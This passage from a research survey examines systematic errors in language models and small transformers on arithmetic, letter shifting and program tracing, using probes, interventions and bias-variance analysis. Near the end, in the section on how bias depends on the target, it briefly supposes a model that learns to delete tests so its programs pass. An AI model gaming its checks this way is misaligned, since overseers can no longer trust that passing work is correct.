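GPT-4 sometimes shifted letters in the wrong direction. For shifts of 20, 21, 22 and 23, the shifts it used clustered around two values, the correct one and the one that results from going the wrong way. A random wrong letter would match the second value only one time in 25. Errors of this kind are principled failures, because the procedure is right except for the direction. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute only some of GPT-4's errors to this confusion, and others may have been random.

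The pattern of right answers also suggests that GPT-4 could shift letters in either direction. Its accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, as we would expect if it took the shorter direction and each extra place added some risk of error. Accuracy jumped at 13, even though that shift is the furthest from both ends and should have been the hardest. GPT-4 probably relied partly on memory for it, since 13 is by far the most common shift on the web.

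GPT-4 sometimes wrote one set of letters and then gave a different word. For example, it might spell out S, T, A, Z and then answer "stay". With a shift of 4, it got letters wrong but still gave the right final answer for 34 out of 100 common words, compared with only 1 out of 100 nonsense words. For another 14 of the nonsense words, it got every letter right but gave the wrong final answer. A researcher who saw only the final answers would notice the drift towards likelier text but could easily miss the wrong shifts.

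Written steps are useful evidence only if the model uses them, and GPT-4 seems to have used them here. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, its performance fell to about what it had been without any steps.

### Where an error enters the working

If a model writes out all its steps, researchers can check each one separately. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, did this for multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list, using GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3 that they had trained on the tasks. They compared each step with a correct calculation and sorted the errors into three types:

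- A local error is a wrong result from correct inputs. In 7 × 49, writing 7 × 9 = 61 would be one.
- A propagation error is a correct calculation from a wrong input, such as carrying the 6 from that 61 and everything else that follows from it.
- A restoration error is a right result from a wrong calculation.

The carried 6 in this example is still correct, because 7 × 9 is 63, so the slip changes only the last digit and gives 341 instead of 343. A wrong carry would affect the higher digits.

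Almost all the early steps were correct, but far fewer of the later ones were. Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models could do single steps, perhaps from memory, but could not combine them into a whole solution.

The second finding is weak evidence for that conclusion. If each of ten steps depends on the one before, a single slip at the third step produces one local error and up to seven propagation errors, even when the model combines the steps correctly. Occasional independent slips would therefore produce much the same pattern as poor planning.

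The restoration errors are harder to explain this way. When the models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, 82.3% of their correct final answers followed working with at least one error, so the written steps can't fully account for those answers. These models are now several generations old, but the three categories are still useful because they separate the step where the procedure fails from the later steps that carry the error forward.

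### Do models miscount loops in computer programs?

Researchers often ask language models to predict a program's output without running it, and a program can contain the same kind of loop as the long Collatz step. If the Collatz result carried over, many of the models' wrong predictions would match the output the program gives when the loop runs one time too many or too few.

In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict what programs do. They tested the models on a Collatz program, which counts the steps a number takes to reach 1, using nine starting numbers. A version that gave the count directly was right for the four smallest numbers, up to 18, and wrong for the other five. A version that wrote out the program's state after every line was right for eight of the nine.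 For 3,038, it made 619 correct predictions in a row.

Their main results concern accuracy, but they also tested separately how well a model tracks its position in a loop and the values of the variables. They trained a version of the model to predict the state of short programs one to ten lines ahead. It gave the right position in the loop 96.4% of the time, but the right values only 66.8% of the time. This is the reverse of the main Collatz finding, where the arithmetic was right and the number of repetitions was wrong. However, the training explicitly included the position in the loop, which the Collatz networks never saw. Without the training, Llama got the position right only 12.3% of the time and the values 16.0%.

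In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) examined the written reasoning of four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, as they predicted the results of 427 programs with 12 inputs each. The models predicted between 85% and 98% of the results correctly, depending on the model and the type of input. Researchers then read the reasoning behind each wrong prediction and sorted the errors by hand.

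Of about 1,400 errors on valid inputs, nearly half were computation errors, such as a wrong sum or binary conversion. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash added 2, 3, 1 and 2 to get 9 instead of 8, and the mistake carried through the later passes of the loop. Only about 6% were control-flow errors, which are wrong decisions about whether to enter a branch or continue a loop.

Some of the errors involved a wrong number of passes through a loop. DeepSeek-R1 went on to another pass when the loop should have ended, and Claude 4 Sonnet listed eleven passes for a loop that never runs. Other errors of this kind may have been put in different categories. When Gemini counted 96 items in a list of 100, the researchers recorded a computation error, but with that count, a loop over the list would have made four passes too few.

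For 439 computation errors, Abdollahi and colleagues gave the model the correct value for the step that had gone wrong and had it finish the problem again. This fixed 258 of them, or about 59%. In those cases the rest of the procedure may well have been sound. But the model could also have changed its other steps on the second attempt, so a fair comparison would need a group of problems where it tried again without the correction.

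A model can make a mistake in a loop and still follow the next line of code correctly from that mistake. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) gives one example in its category for models that lose track of a loop. Claude Haiku 4.5 got the number of passes right but started the loop counter at 1 instead of 2. The next line uses the counter to split a list in two, and the model wrote down exactly the two parts that line produces when the counter is 1.

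These categories come from reading the models' working, and we can't tell from them how often a wrong output is the one a miscounted loop would produce. Broader categories help even less. In *RepoReasoner* (2026), which uses code from whole software projects, 50.0% to 82.9% of errors, depending on the model, fall into one group, outputs with the right format but the wrong content. No published study appears to have systematically compared wrong outputs with what the same program would produce if its loop ran one more or one fewer time.

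The comparison would be easy to make with a program that gives unrelated numbers after successive passes. The Collatz counting program is a poor choice because stopping one pass early changes its answer by only 1, and a good guess might also be off by 1. A better program could start with 12 and, on each pass, multiply by 17, add 5 and keep the last three digits. The first six passes give 209, 558, 491, 352, 989 and 818. If the program should stop after five passes, the right answer is 989. A model that did one pass too few would answer 352, and one that did one too many would answer 818.

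There are 999 possible wrong answers, so a random wrong answer would match one of these two about 0.2% of the time, or about once in 500. If researchers allowed any wrong number of passes up to 20, the rate would rise to about 2%, which is still low enough for a clear result. The models would have to answer without writing out their steps or running the program, since otherwise researchers could just count the passes.

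Another explanation would need ruling out. The model may have misread the programming language's convention for where a loop ends. In Python, a loop over range(1, 5) runs four times, and a model that took it to run five times would give the same wrong answer as one that lost count. Asking the same questions in plain words ("repeat this four times") would separate the two explanations.

The other explanation is that the model favours answers that are more common in text. When McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of 29 letters to count, it answered 30. That looks like one step too many, but 30 is also much more common than 29 in ordinary text. A program with a loop that should run 31 times would help to tell the two explanations apart. A model that habitually runs one pass too many would give the result for 32 passes, while one that favours the more common number would give the result for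 30.

*CodeSense* (2025) already includes some of the questions needed for a further check, because it tests whether models can predict how many times a loop will run and what value a variable has after it. If a model's wrong value matched the number of passes it had separately given for the same loop, that would be much stronger evidence that it had miscounted than the wrong value alone. This comparison calls for some caution, though, because many of the Collatz networks did worse at stating loop lengths than at using them.

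## Looking inside: is the inferred procedure there?

Wrong answers can show that a network behaves as if it followed a certain procedure, but other procedures can give the same answers. Researchers who have a copy of the network can go further by recording its internal activity and looking for the quantities that the procedure needs. Most of this work concerns addition, where researchers know to look for the sum of the digits in each column and the carry into it.

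### Probes and interventions

A transformer's internal activity consists of lists of numbers, one for each input and output token at every layer. In Qwen3-4B, a small open language model from Alibaba, each list has 2,560 numbers.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one quantity from this activity. To look for the carry, researchers run the network on thousands of sums, record its activity just before it writes a certain digit, and label each record with the true carry. They train the probe on most of the records and test it on the rest. If carries of 0, 1 and 2 are equally common, guessing is right a third of the time. A probe that is right 97% of the time therefore shows that the activity contains information about the carry, but not that the network uses it.

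An intervention tests for use. Researchers change the activity, let the network finish and see what happens to the answer. They can do this in several ways:

- Ablation switches off one part of the network or fixes it at its average value.
- Patching copies activity from one question into another. Suppose the network is working on 52 + 31 and researchers insert one part's activity from 14 + 22. If the answer moves from 83 towards 36, that part carries information that the network uses.
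- Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activity, such as the average difference between sums with a carry of 2 and sums with a carry of 1.

### A small network that fails on long carry chains

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, using 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums. Like a language model, it writes the answer from left to right, so carries pose the same difficulty.

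The layer has three attention heads, the parts that bring information from one position to another. For most digits of the answer, each head looks at a different column: the digit's own column, the next one to the right, and the one after that. Quirke and Barez inferred this procedure:

1. Add the two digits in the column and keep only the last digit of the result.
2. Add 1 if the digits in the next column to the right come to 10 or more.
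3. Add 1 if the digits in that next column come to exactly 9 and those in the one after it come to 10 or more.

This procedure works for 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry from the units passes through one column that sums to 9. It fails for 445 + 555 = 1000, because the thousands digit depends on the units, three columns away, and the procedure uses digits no more than two columns to the right.

Ablation supports part of this account. Quirke and Barez measured the network's loss, which rises as the network gives the right digits less probability. On sums without carries, switching off the head that reads the digit's own column raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while switching off either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. They propose that the rest of the layer combines the three heads' results using a memorised lookup table of 60 cases, but they did not test this.

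The mechanism is a good explanation of a failure that was already known, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Quirke and Barez write in their introduction that analysis predicted this rare case and experiments then confirmed it, but the body of the paper reports the failure before the mechanism. They sorted the training examples by type of carry, and the loss curves showed that the network did badly on long chains of carries. They had some reason to expect this, because they had already worked out which operations any addition procedure needs, and long chains were the hardest and rarest case on that list. But the paper does not describe anyone deducing the failure from the network's own mechanism and then testing for it.

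Predicting the exact wrong digits might also have exposed a flaw in the account. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that the one-layer network answers 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. The three-step procedure gives 0001, because step 3 carries the 1 from the units through the tens and into the hundreds. Steps 1 and 2 alone give 0901. So either the network sometimes fails to apply step 3, or the published procedure takes account of one more column than the network does.

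The later study gives better evidence that the limited reach of a single layer causes the failure. Training a one-layer network on more long chains made it learn faster, but neither this nor adding heads lowered its final loss. Using two layers with three heads each did. If a shortage of examples had been the cause, the extra chains should have lowered the final loss, since additional long loops helped the base-24 Collatz network.

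Of the 46 networks in that study, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. According to Quirke and colleagues, the accurate networks sort columns into three kinds. A column whose two digits add up to 10 or more always carries, one whose digits add up to 8 or less never does, and one whose digits add up to 9 carries only if the column to its right does. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens each add up to 9 and the units add up to 13. The units carry, so the tens and then the hundreds carry too, and the answer is 1003.

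They then tested this procedure by intervening in four of the networks. When they swapped in activity that differed only in the deciding carry, only the digit that depended on it changed, and control swaps had no such effect. In a five-digit network, they also kept only the 48 parts that their analysis had picked out and fixed the other 104 at their average values. The network kept 94% of its accuracy, or 62% under a harsher version of the test. It kept none of its accuracy when the 48 parts were chosen at random.

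*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found a similar division of work in other small networks. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, and the second decides where a carry is needed and adds it. Kruthoff reports only suggestive evidence of the same division in three language models with 7 billion adjustable numbers each.

### Noisy carries in a language model

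Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B, which writes each digit as a separate token, adds three ten-digit numbers. They gave the model 10,000 sums and stopped each answer at the first wrong digit, so that no error could result from an earlier one.

Their explanation depends on a quantity they call the carry potential, whose whole-number part is the carry into a column. To calculate it, we add up the digits in each column to the right, divide the nearest total by 10, the next by 100 and so on, and add the results. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. The digits in the hundreds column add up to 5, so the hundreds digit of the answer is 6, and the full answer is 651.

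Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry potential with some error and then rounds the estimate down. A small error makes no difference when the carry potential is 1.51. But in 166 + 266 + 366 = 798, the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.98. If the estimate is too high by 0.03, it comes to 2.01 and rounds down to a carry of 2 instead of 1, so the hundreds digit is one too high, 8 instead of 7.

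They assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation σ. If d is the fractional part of the carry potential, the probability of a wrong carry is

Q(d/σ) + Q((1 − d)/σ)

where Q(x) is the probability that a normally distributed number lies more than x standard deviations above its mean. The first term covers estimates that fall below the whole number, and the second covers estimates that reach the next one. Wen and colleagues estimated σ at about 0.05. With that value, the formula gives an error rate of about 2% at a carry potential of 1.90, 16% at 1.95, 34% at 1.98 and practically zero at 1.51.

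The model's errors broadly followed this curve. Its error rate was high near whole numbers and low halfway between them, and the formula accounted for 80% of the variation (R² = 0.80). This figure excludes errors that were not off by one, as well as ranges of carry potential with few examples. But the great majority of errors were off by one. At the fifth digit of the answer, 657 of 705 errors (93%) were off by one, compared with about 22% expected if the wrong digits were random (counting 0 and 9 as neighbours).

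The formula fitted somewhat less well for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with an R² of about 0.7. The estimated σ for Qwen3-4B rose to 0.12 when the model added four numbers and 0.25 when it added five. At σ = 0.25, the formula gives an error rate of nearly 5% even when the carry potential is halfway between whole numbers. The close carry errors of deployed models also fit this account, because a neighbouring column that comes to 9 or 10 puts the carry potential within about 0.1 of a whole number.

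These results are good evidence that the model has trouble when the true value is near a boundary. They are weaker evidence that it computes a single number and rounds it, since almost any approximate method would do worst there. Wen and colleagues always took the most probable digit, so the model would repeat the same error on the same question. The "noise" is therefore variation from one sum to another, and it may have definite causes in the digits.

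### Is the right answer still readable?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the model often has the right carry potential and goes wrong only when it turns this into a digit. They trained probes on the activity of the last layer, just before the model writes the fifth digit. The probes identified the model's own output with 98.8% accuracy, the carry with 96.8% and the correct digit with 94.9%. The last figure is not strong support for their conclusion, because the model's digit is usually correct, and a probe could score well by reading the digit the model is about to write. The conclusion depends on how well the probes do when the model is wrong.

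Their correction method helps to answer this. It uses one probe to read the last digit of the column sum and another to estimate the carry potential, then checks whether the model's digit fits both. Suppose the column sum is 5 and the estimated carry potential is 1.51. The digit should be 6, so if the model writes 7, the method changes it to 6. Because the estimates are imprecise, the method can allow a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, an estimate of 1.95 could mean a carry of 1 or 2, so the method accepts either 6 or 7.

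| Method | Wrong digits repaired | Right digits spoiled | Digits right | Whole sums right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 86.3% | 28.1% |
| Two probes, tolerance 0.1 | 30.5% | 1.9% | 89.6% | 32.4% |
| Two probes, no tolerance | 44.4% | 5.9% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| One probe for the right digit | 31.7% | 2.4% | 89.1% | 30.0% |

Without the tolerance, the method corrects more wrong digits but also changes so many right ones that it gets fewer whole sums right than the model alone. In the other two versions, the probes recover the right digit in fewer than a third of errors.

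Wen and colleagues also supplied one of the two quantities and used a probe to read the other. When they supplied the true carry, they repaired 69% of wrong digits, so the column sum was readable in 69% of errors. When they supplied the true column sum, the carry was readable in 65%. However, most errors occur where two carries are almost equally plausible, so a guess between those two would be right about half the time. When both quantities came from probes, the repair rate was 42%.

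When the model got a digit wrong, these probes could sometimes recover the right answer, but in most cases they could not. We would expect this if the model's estimate of the carry potential is itself inaccurate. If the model had the right estimate and only rounded it badly, a probe should recover the right carry much more often.

The repairs also are not concentrated on the errors that the theory explains. At the fifth digit, the method fixed 96 of the 657 off-by-one errors (15%) and 12 of the 48 other errors (25%). The tolerance probably explains this, since it makes the method leave close calls unchanged, and they produce most of the off-by-one errors.

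Wen and colleagues also steered the network by pushing its activity along the line from its typical state for a carry of 1 to its typical state for a carry of 2. They used sums in which the column sum ended in 3, so a carry of 1 gives the digit 4 and a carry of 2 gives 5. In their four examples, the two wrong digits changed after a smaller push than the two right ones. The wrong digits had carry potentials close to 2, while the right ones had carry potentials of 1.62 and 2.36.

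This order fits the theory, but the intervention was at the last layer, where moving from one state to the other also means moving from "write 4" to "write 5". A large enough push in that direction would change the digit however the model had computed it. Intervening at an earlier layer, before the model has determined the digit, would give better evidence about the carry.

### Multiplication errors follow a different pattern

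In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested whether the noisy-carry account extends to multiplication. They gave five small language models 16,991 problems, ranging from single-digit to three-digit by four-digit multiplication, and asked for the answer directly.

For products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the best fit of the formula had an R² of −1.74, which means that it fit worse than a flat line at the average error rate. A perfect fit has an R² of 1, and the flat line has an R² of 0. The errors did not cluster near whole-number carry potentials as they had in addition.

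Long multiplication involves much larger carries, which may be part of the reason. When we add three numbers, the carry potential is always below 3. In 99 × 99, the tens column adds up to 81 + 81 = 162, plus 8 carried from the units, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 17. The model also has to multiply the digits before it can add anything, and it may not follow the steps of long multiplication. The result shows that the account doesn't extend to multiplication in this form, but it doesn't undermine the account for addition.

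Bolton and colleagues found a different pattern in the tens column, where wrong digits usually had the same parity (odd or even) as the right ones. For example, 23 × 47 is 1,081, so the right tens digit is 8. Four of the nine possible wrong digits (0, 2, 4 and 6) are also even, so a random wrong digit would have the right parity 44.4% of the time. Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong tens digits, and 92.7% of them had the right parity.

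These errors are structured, although the rule only narrows the wrong digit to four candidates. The rule also doesn't hold in every column. In the units column, 89.8% of wrong digits kept the right parity, but the chance baseline is 79.1% because three-quarters of all products are even and the model tends to output even digits there. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits had the wrong parity, and 64% and 85% were off by one.

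| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Llama and Gemma showed no effect. Llama's tokenizer groups up to three digits into one token, but the pattern still did not appear when Bolton and colleagues put spaces between the digits, and Gemma's tokenizer already separates them. Both models got most products wrong and may have been close to guessing on the larger ones. Low accuracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of the three-digit products right, yet 91% of its wrong hundreds digits had the right parity. Qwen3.5-0.8B was the most accurate of the five models but showed a much weaker effect than Qwen3.5-2B.

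Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5-2B tracks a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than the digit itself. They examined only the model's outputs and left the search for a parity signal inside the model to future work.

### Circles or many small rules

Two studies of how language models do arithmetic with short numbers offer possible explanations for errors that preserve parity. Both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two older open language models, but they describe the mechanism very differently.

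Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave these models and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. For instance, 37 is in the same place as 7, 17 and 27 on the circle of 10, and in the same place as every other odd number on the circle of 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combined shape a helix.

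They argue that the models add by turning these circles, as in the Clock procedure. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number and patched in activity for the right one. The real activity raised the right answer's score by 8.34. An artificial version, built only from the line and the four circles, raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the method does not find a useful helix in just any data. But they could not find the central step, in which the model adds the two angles.

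In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the four basic operations and concluded that the models follow no single procedure. They found that many neurons, the individual units within a layer, each respond to one simple pattern in the question. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of answers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each make 158 slightly more probable, and together they make it the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

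Their evidence also comes from interventions. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic, and 91% of these fitted one of their types of rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one type, accuracy on the questions that type covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other questions fell less.

The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to every even answer follows a simple rule and also reads the circle of 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the most important neurons in GPT-J respond in waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. They accept that the Clock procedure may be only one of several methods the model uses. Nikankin and colleagues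 accept that repeating patterns matter but consider them only part of the mechanism.

If a model adds with circles, its errors should depend on which circle it gets wrong. For 37 + 45, which is 82, a model that misplaced the sum on the circle of 100 but got the last digit right might answer 72 or 92. A model that got the parity and rough size right but misplaced the sum on the circle of 5 might answer 80 or 84. The same kinds of error should appear for all pairs of numbers, because every sum uses the same circles.

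A collection of small rules should produce patchier errors, since each rule covers only some questions and may respond weakly to some of those. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 questions that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. Slightly more rules applied to the questions it got wrong, although they had expected fewer. On those questions, the neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. This helps explain why the model fails on them, but not which wrong answer it gives.

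An answer of 84 instead of 82 fits both accounts. One rule for even answers and another for answers between 80 and 90 would support 84, as would a correct circle of 2. The parity errors in multiplication also fit both accounts. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a circle of 2 in Llama 3.1 8B, but the smaller Llama that Bolton and colleagues tested did not preserve parity. Even if the smaller model has the same circles, they do not guarantee errors that preserve parity.

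Interventions could separate the accounts better than errors in normal use. If the model depends on a circle of 2, removing that circle alone should cause parity errors in all kinds of sums. If it depends on separate rules, switching off the neurons for one rule should cause errors mainly on the questions that rule covers. The experiments with separate rules only partly support the second prediction, because accuracy also fell somewhat on questions outside a rule's range.

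### When a probe reads something the network does not use

Gomezjurado Gonzalez used probes to test whether a network can learn something long before its answers show it. The network was trained to compute a single Collatz step, which halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. Like Charton and Narayanan's networks, it had an encoder for the input and a decoder for the answer. In base 8, after 2,000 training steps, a probe of the encoder's activity classified inputs as odd or even with 99.7% accuracy. At that point only 38% of the network's answers were right, and its accuracy did not jump until about step 44,000.

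Gomezjurado Gonzalez concludes that the encoder learns the useful structure early and that the decoder takes much longer to learn to use it. The probe alone is poor evidence for this, because a number in base 8 is odd exactly when its last digit is odd. The probe therefore only has to recognise the last digit, which the encoder receives as input. The study does not report the same probe on an untrained encoder, which would show how much of the 99.7% came from training.

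Other results from the study support the same conclusion. By step 2,000, probes of the encoder could read the last three binary digits of the input almost perfectly, but the last base-8 digit alone determines all three. The fourth-to-last binary digit, which depends on the second-to-last base-8 digit, took longer to become readable. In one analysis, a probe read it correctly only 67.6% of the time at step 2,000 and about 96% of the time by step 130,000.

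The interventions are more informative. When Gomezjurado Gonzalez combined a fully trained encoder with a new decoder, the network reached 70% accuracy at step 24,000, compared with step 66,000 for a network trained from scratch. In another experiment, a trained encoder with the decoder from step 2,000 reached 97.6%, compared with 86.1% for normal training. These results suggest a good encoder makes the decoder's task much easier. But both experiments used an encoder from the end of training, so they do not show that the encoder was already good enough at step 2,000.

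The advantage in final accuracy was also unreliable. In two repetitions with different training data, networks with a trained encoder and a new decoder ended at 54.4% and 93.6%, while those trained from scratch ended at 94.4% and 96.4%.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez also removed the pattern that the parity probe relied on and ran the decoder without it. Accuracy fell by at most 8.2 percentage points, at step 18,000, and by only 0.3 points at step 22,000. The decoder therefore made some use of this pattern for a while but later barely depended on it, although it may have obtained the same information from the rest of the activity.

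A probe can read a quantity from a network's activity even if the network never computes it. The activity contains traces of the whole input, which determines the right answer, so a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the answer itself. Simple probes reduce this risk but do not remove it when the quantity is as easy to find as parity in base 8. A convincing result needs a comparison with an untrained network and an intervention showing that changing the quantity changes the output as the proposed procedure predicts. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the network may store the quantity in a form the probe cannot read.

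Quirke and colleagues come closest to this standard, working with small networks that almost never fail. The same methods could help decide whether Charton and Narayanan's networks use a general template or separate fractions. A base such as 27 would suit this test, because no single digit reveals the loop lengths in that base.

The input 19 needs two up-steps and two halvings (19 → 29 → 44 → 22 → 11), while 9 needs one of each. Researchers could look for activity that represents the number of halvings separately from the number of up-steps, and replace that activity for 19 with the corresponding activity for 9. A network with a template should then apply two up-steps and one halving to 19 and answer 22. A network with only separate fractions should have no such activity. Replacing all the activity that identifies the class of input would make it apply the fraction for one up-step and one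 halving, (3 × 19 + 1)/4 = 14.5, so it should answer about 14 or 15.

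## How much of the error is systematic: repeated attempts, task length and agreement between models

Most of the experiments described so far asked a network each question once. When a language model draws its tokens at random, one wrong answer can't show whether the model always fails on that question or failed by chance on that attempt. Researchers have tried to find out by repeating questions, measuring how accuracy falls as a task gets longer, and checking whether different models give the same wrong answer.

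### Repeated attempts at the same question

Suppose a question has four options and the right one is A. One model answers C on all ten attempts. Another answers B three times, C four times and D three times. Both are always wrong, but only the first makes the same mistake every time. Statisticians use "bias" for the consistent part of an error and "variance" for the part that changes between attempts.

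In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to AI models. They split a model's error into bias² + variance, and define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. Error-incoherence is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time and approaches 1 as the model's errors become entirely random.

They calculated this in three ways and got similar results. The one based on the Brier score, a standard measure of error for predictions, is easy to work out by hand. We write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and average the ten attempts. For the second model, the average is (0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Bias² is the squared distance between this average and the right answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), which is 1² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 1.34. Variance is the average squared distance between each answer and the average,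 which is 0.66.

| Ten answers (A is right) | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C ten times | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B three times, C four times, D three times | 1.34 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| A three times, B three times, C twice, D twice | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| A nine times, C once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

Two-thirds of the error from the scattered wrong answers still counts as bias, because the model never chose A. The model that is right nine times in ten has the highest error-incoherence, even though its only wrong answer is C, the answer the first model always gives. Whenever a model gives only one distinct wrong answer to a question, this version of error-incoherence equals the model's accuracy on that question.

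So error-incoherence measures how much a failure depends on the attempt, but not whether a rule predicts the wrong answer. The pupil who fails to borrow one time in ten would score 0.9, although a teacher could predict every wrong digit. A network that always picks its most probable token scores 0 whatever errors it makes. The base-24 Collatz network does this, so it scores 0 even though its wrong middle digits follow no known rule.

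Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes, all of which write out their reasoning before answering. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to faulty software, and questions about how a model would behave, such as whether it would accept a change to its training objective. The models usually made at least 30 attempts at each question. For each attempted software repair, the researchers recorded which automatic tests the program passed.

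The longer the models reasoned, the more incoherent their errors were. This held on every task, and in the Qwen3 family the trend on the science questions was nearly the same for small and large models. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained the trend. To check this, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate.

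*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026), a forum post, suggests that longer attempts may vary more because of the questions rather than the models. A short argument may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can support any of them.

Another result makes it unlikely that length alone causes the inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues raised the amount of reasoning allowed, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger allowance gives a model more chances to go back and correct itself. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model is having trouble.

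Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each science question 320 times and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. As expected from theory, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias stayed the same. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging 32 answers reduces the variance to about 3% of its original size but leaves slightly more than half of the total error.

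### Are larger models more consistent?

The study grew out of a blog post by one of its authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), which argued that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. In the post's survey, one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it.

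The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as consistent or somewhat less so, but this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The larger transformers had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster with size, so variance made up a larger share of their error. The researchers interpret this as a sign that a network learns the right goal before it learns to pursue it reliably.

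*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that interpretation. RobertM argues that the smaller transformers missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, so we can't learn from their bias whether they had a different goal. RobertM also argues that the results on size are mixed at best and that the abstract of the “Hot Mess” paper emphasises the ones that fit its thesis. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the effect of size is complex but the effect of length is extremely robust. The published results support both claims.

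Mistakes can be systematic. A model that has learned a false date may give it every time, and the Collatz networks make more mistakes on longer loops without becoming any less consistent. One commenter on RobertM's post called even the effect of length obvious, because harder tasks lead to more mistakes and mistakes are a source of variance, but that reasoning assumes the mistakes are random.

### Bias depends on the target

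RobertM mainly objects to the word "incoherence", which in ordinary English suggests confused behaviour. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent even though it hardly ever fails. A rock, to use RobertM's example, would count as perfectly coherent, and so would a broken model that gives the same answer to everything.

One of the study's authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but not the one about the rock. The measure is undefined for a rock until someone states an objective and a way to compare the rock's behavior with what the objective requires.

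Researchers can measure the variance in an AI model's answers by comparing them with one another, but to measure bias they need to know the right answer. Some of the questions Hägele and colleagues asked about how the models would behave were open-ended and had no right answer. For these, they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and reported only how much the lists varied. The lists varied more when the models reasoned for longer, but the researchers could not say what share of the error this variation made up.

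Even when there is a target, the result depends on which one researchers choose. Hägele and colleagues point out that a model can depart from what its training rewarded, and that the reward can differ from what the designers wanted. If training rewards a model whenever a program passes its tests, and the model learns to delete the tests, its behaviour has no bias relative to the reward but a large bias relative to what the designers wanted.

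This applies to the Collatz networks too. When the base-27 network answers 28 for the input 149, its answer is biased relative to the right answer, 7, but correct for a procedure that stops after three halvings. Measuring bias can show that the network's answers are consistently wrong, but it doesn't identify the procedure they fit.

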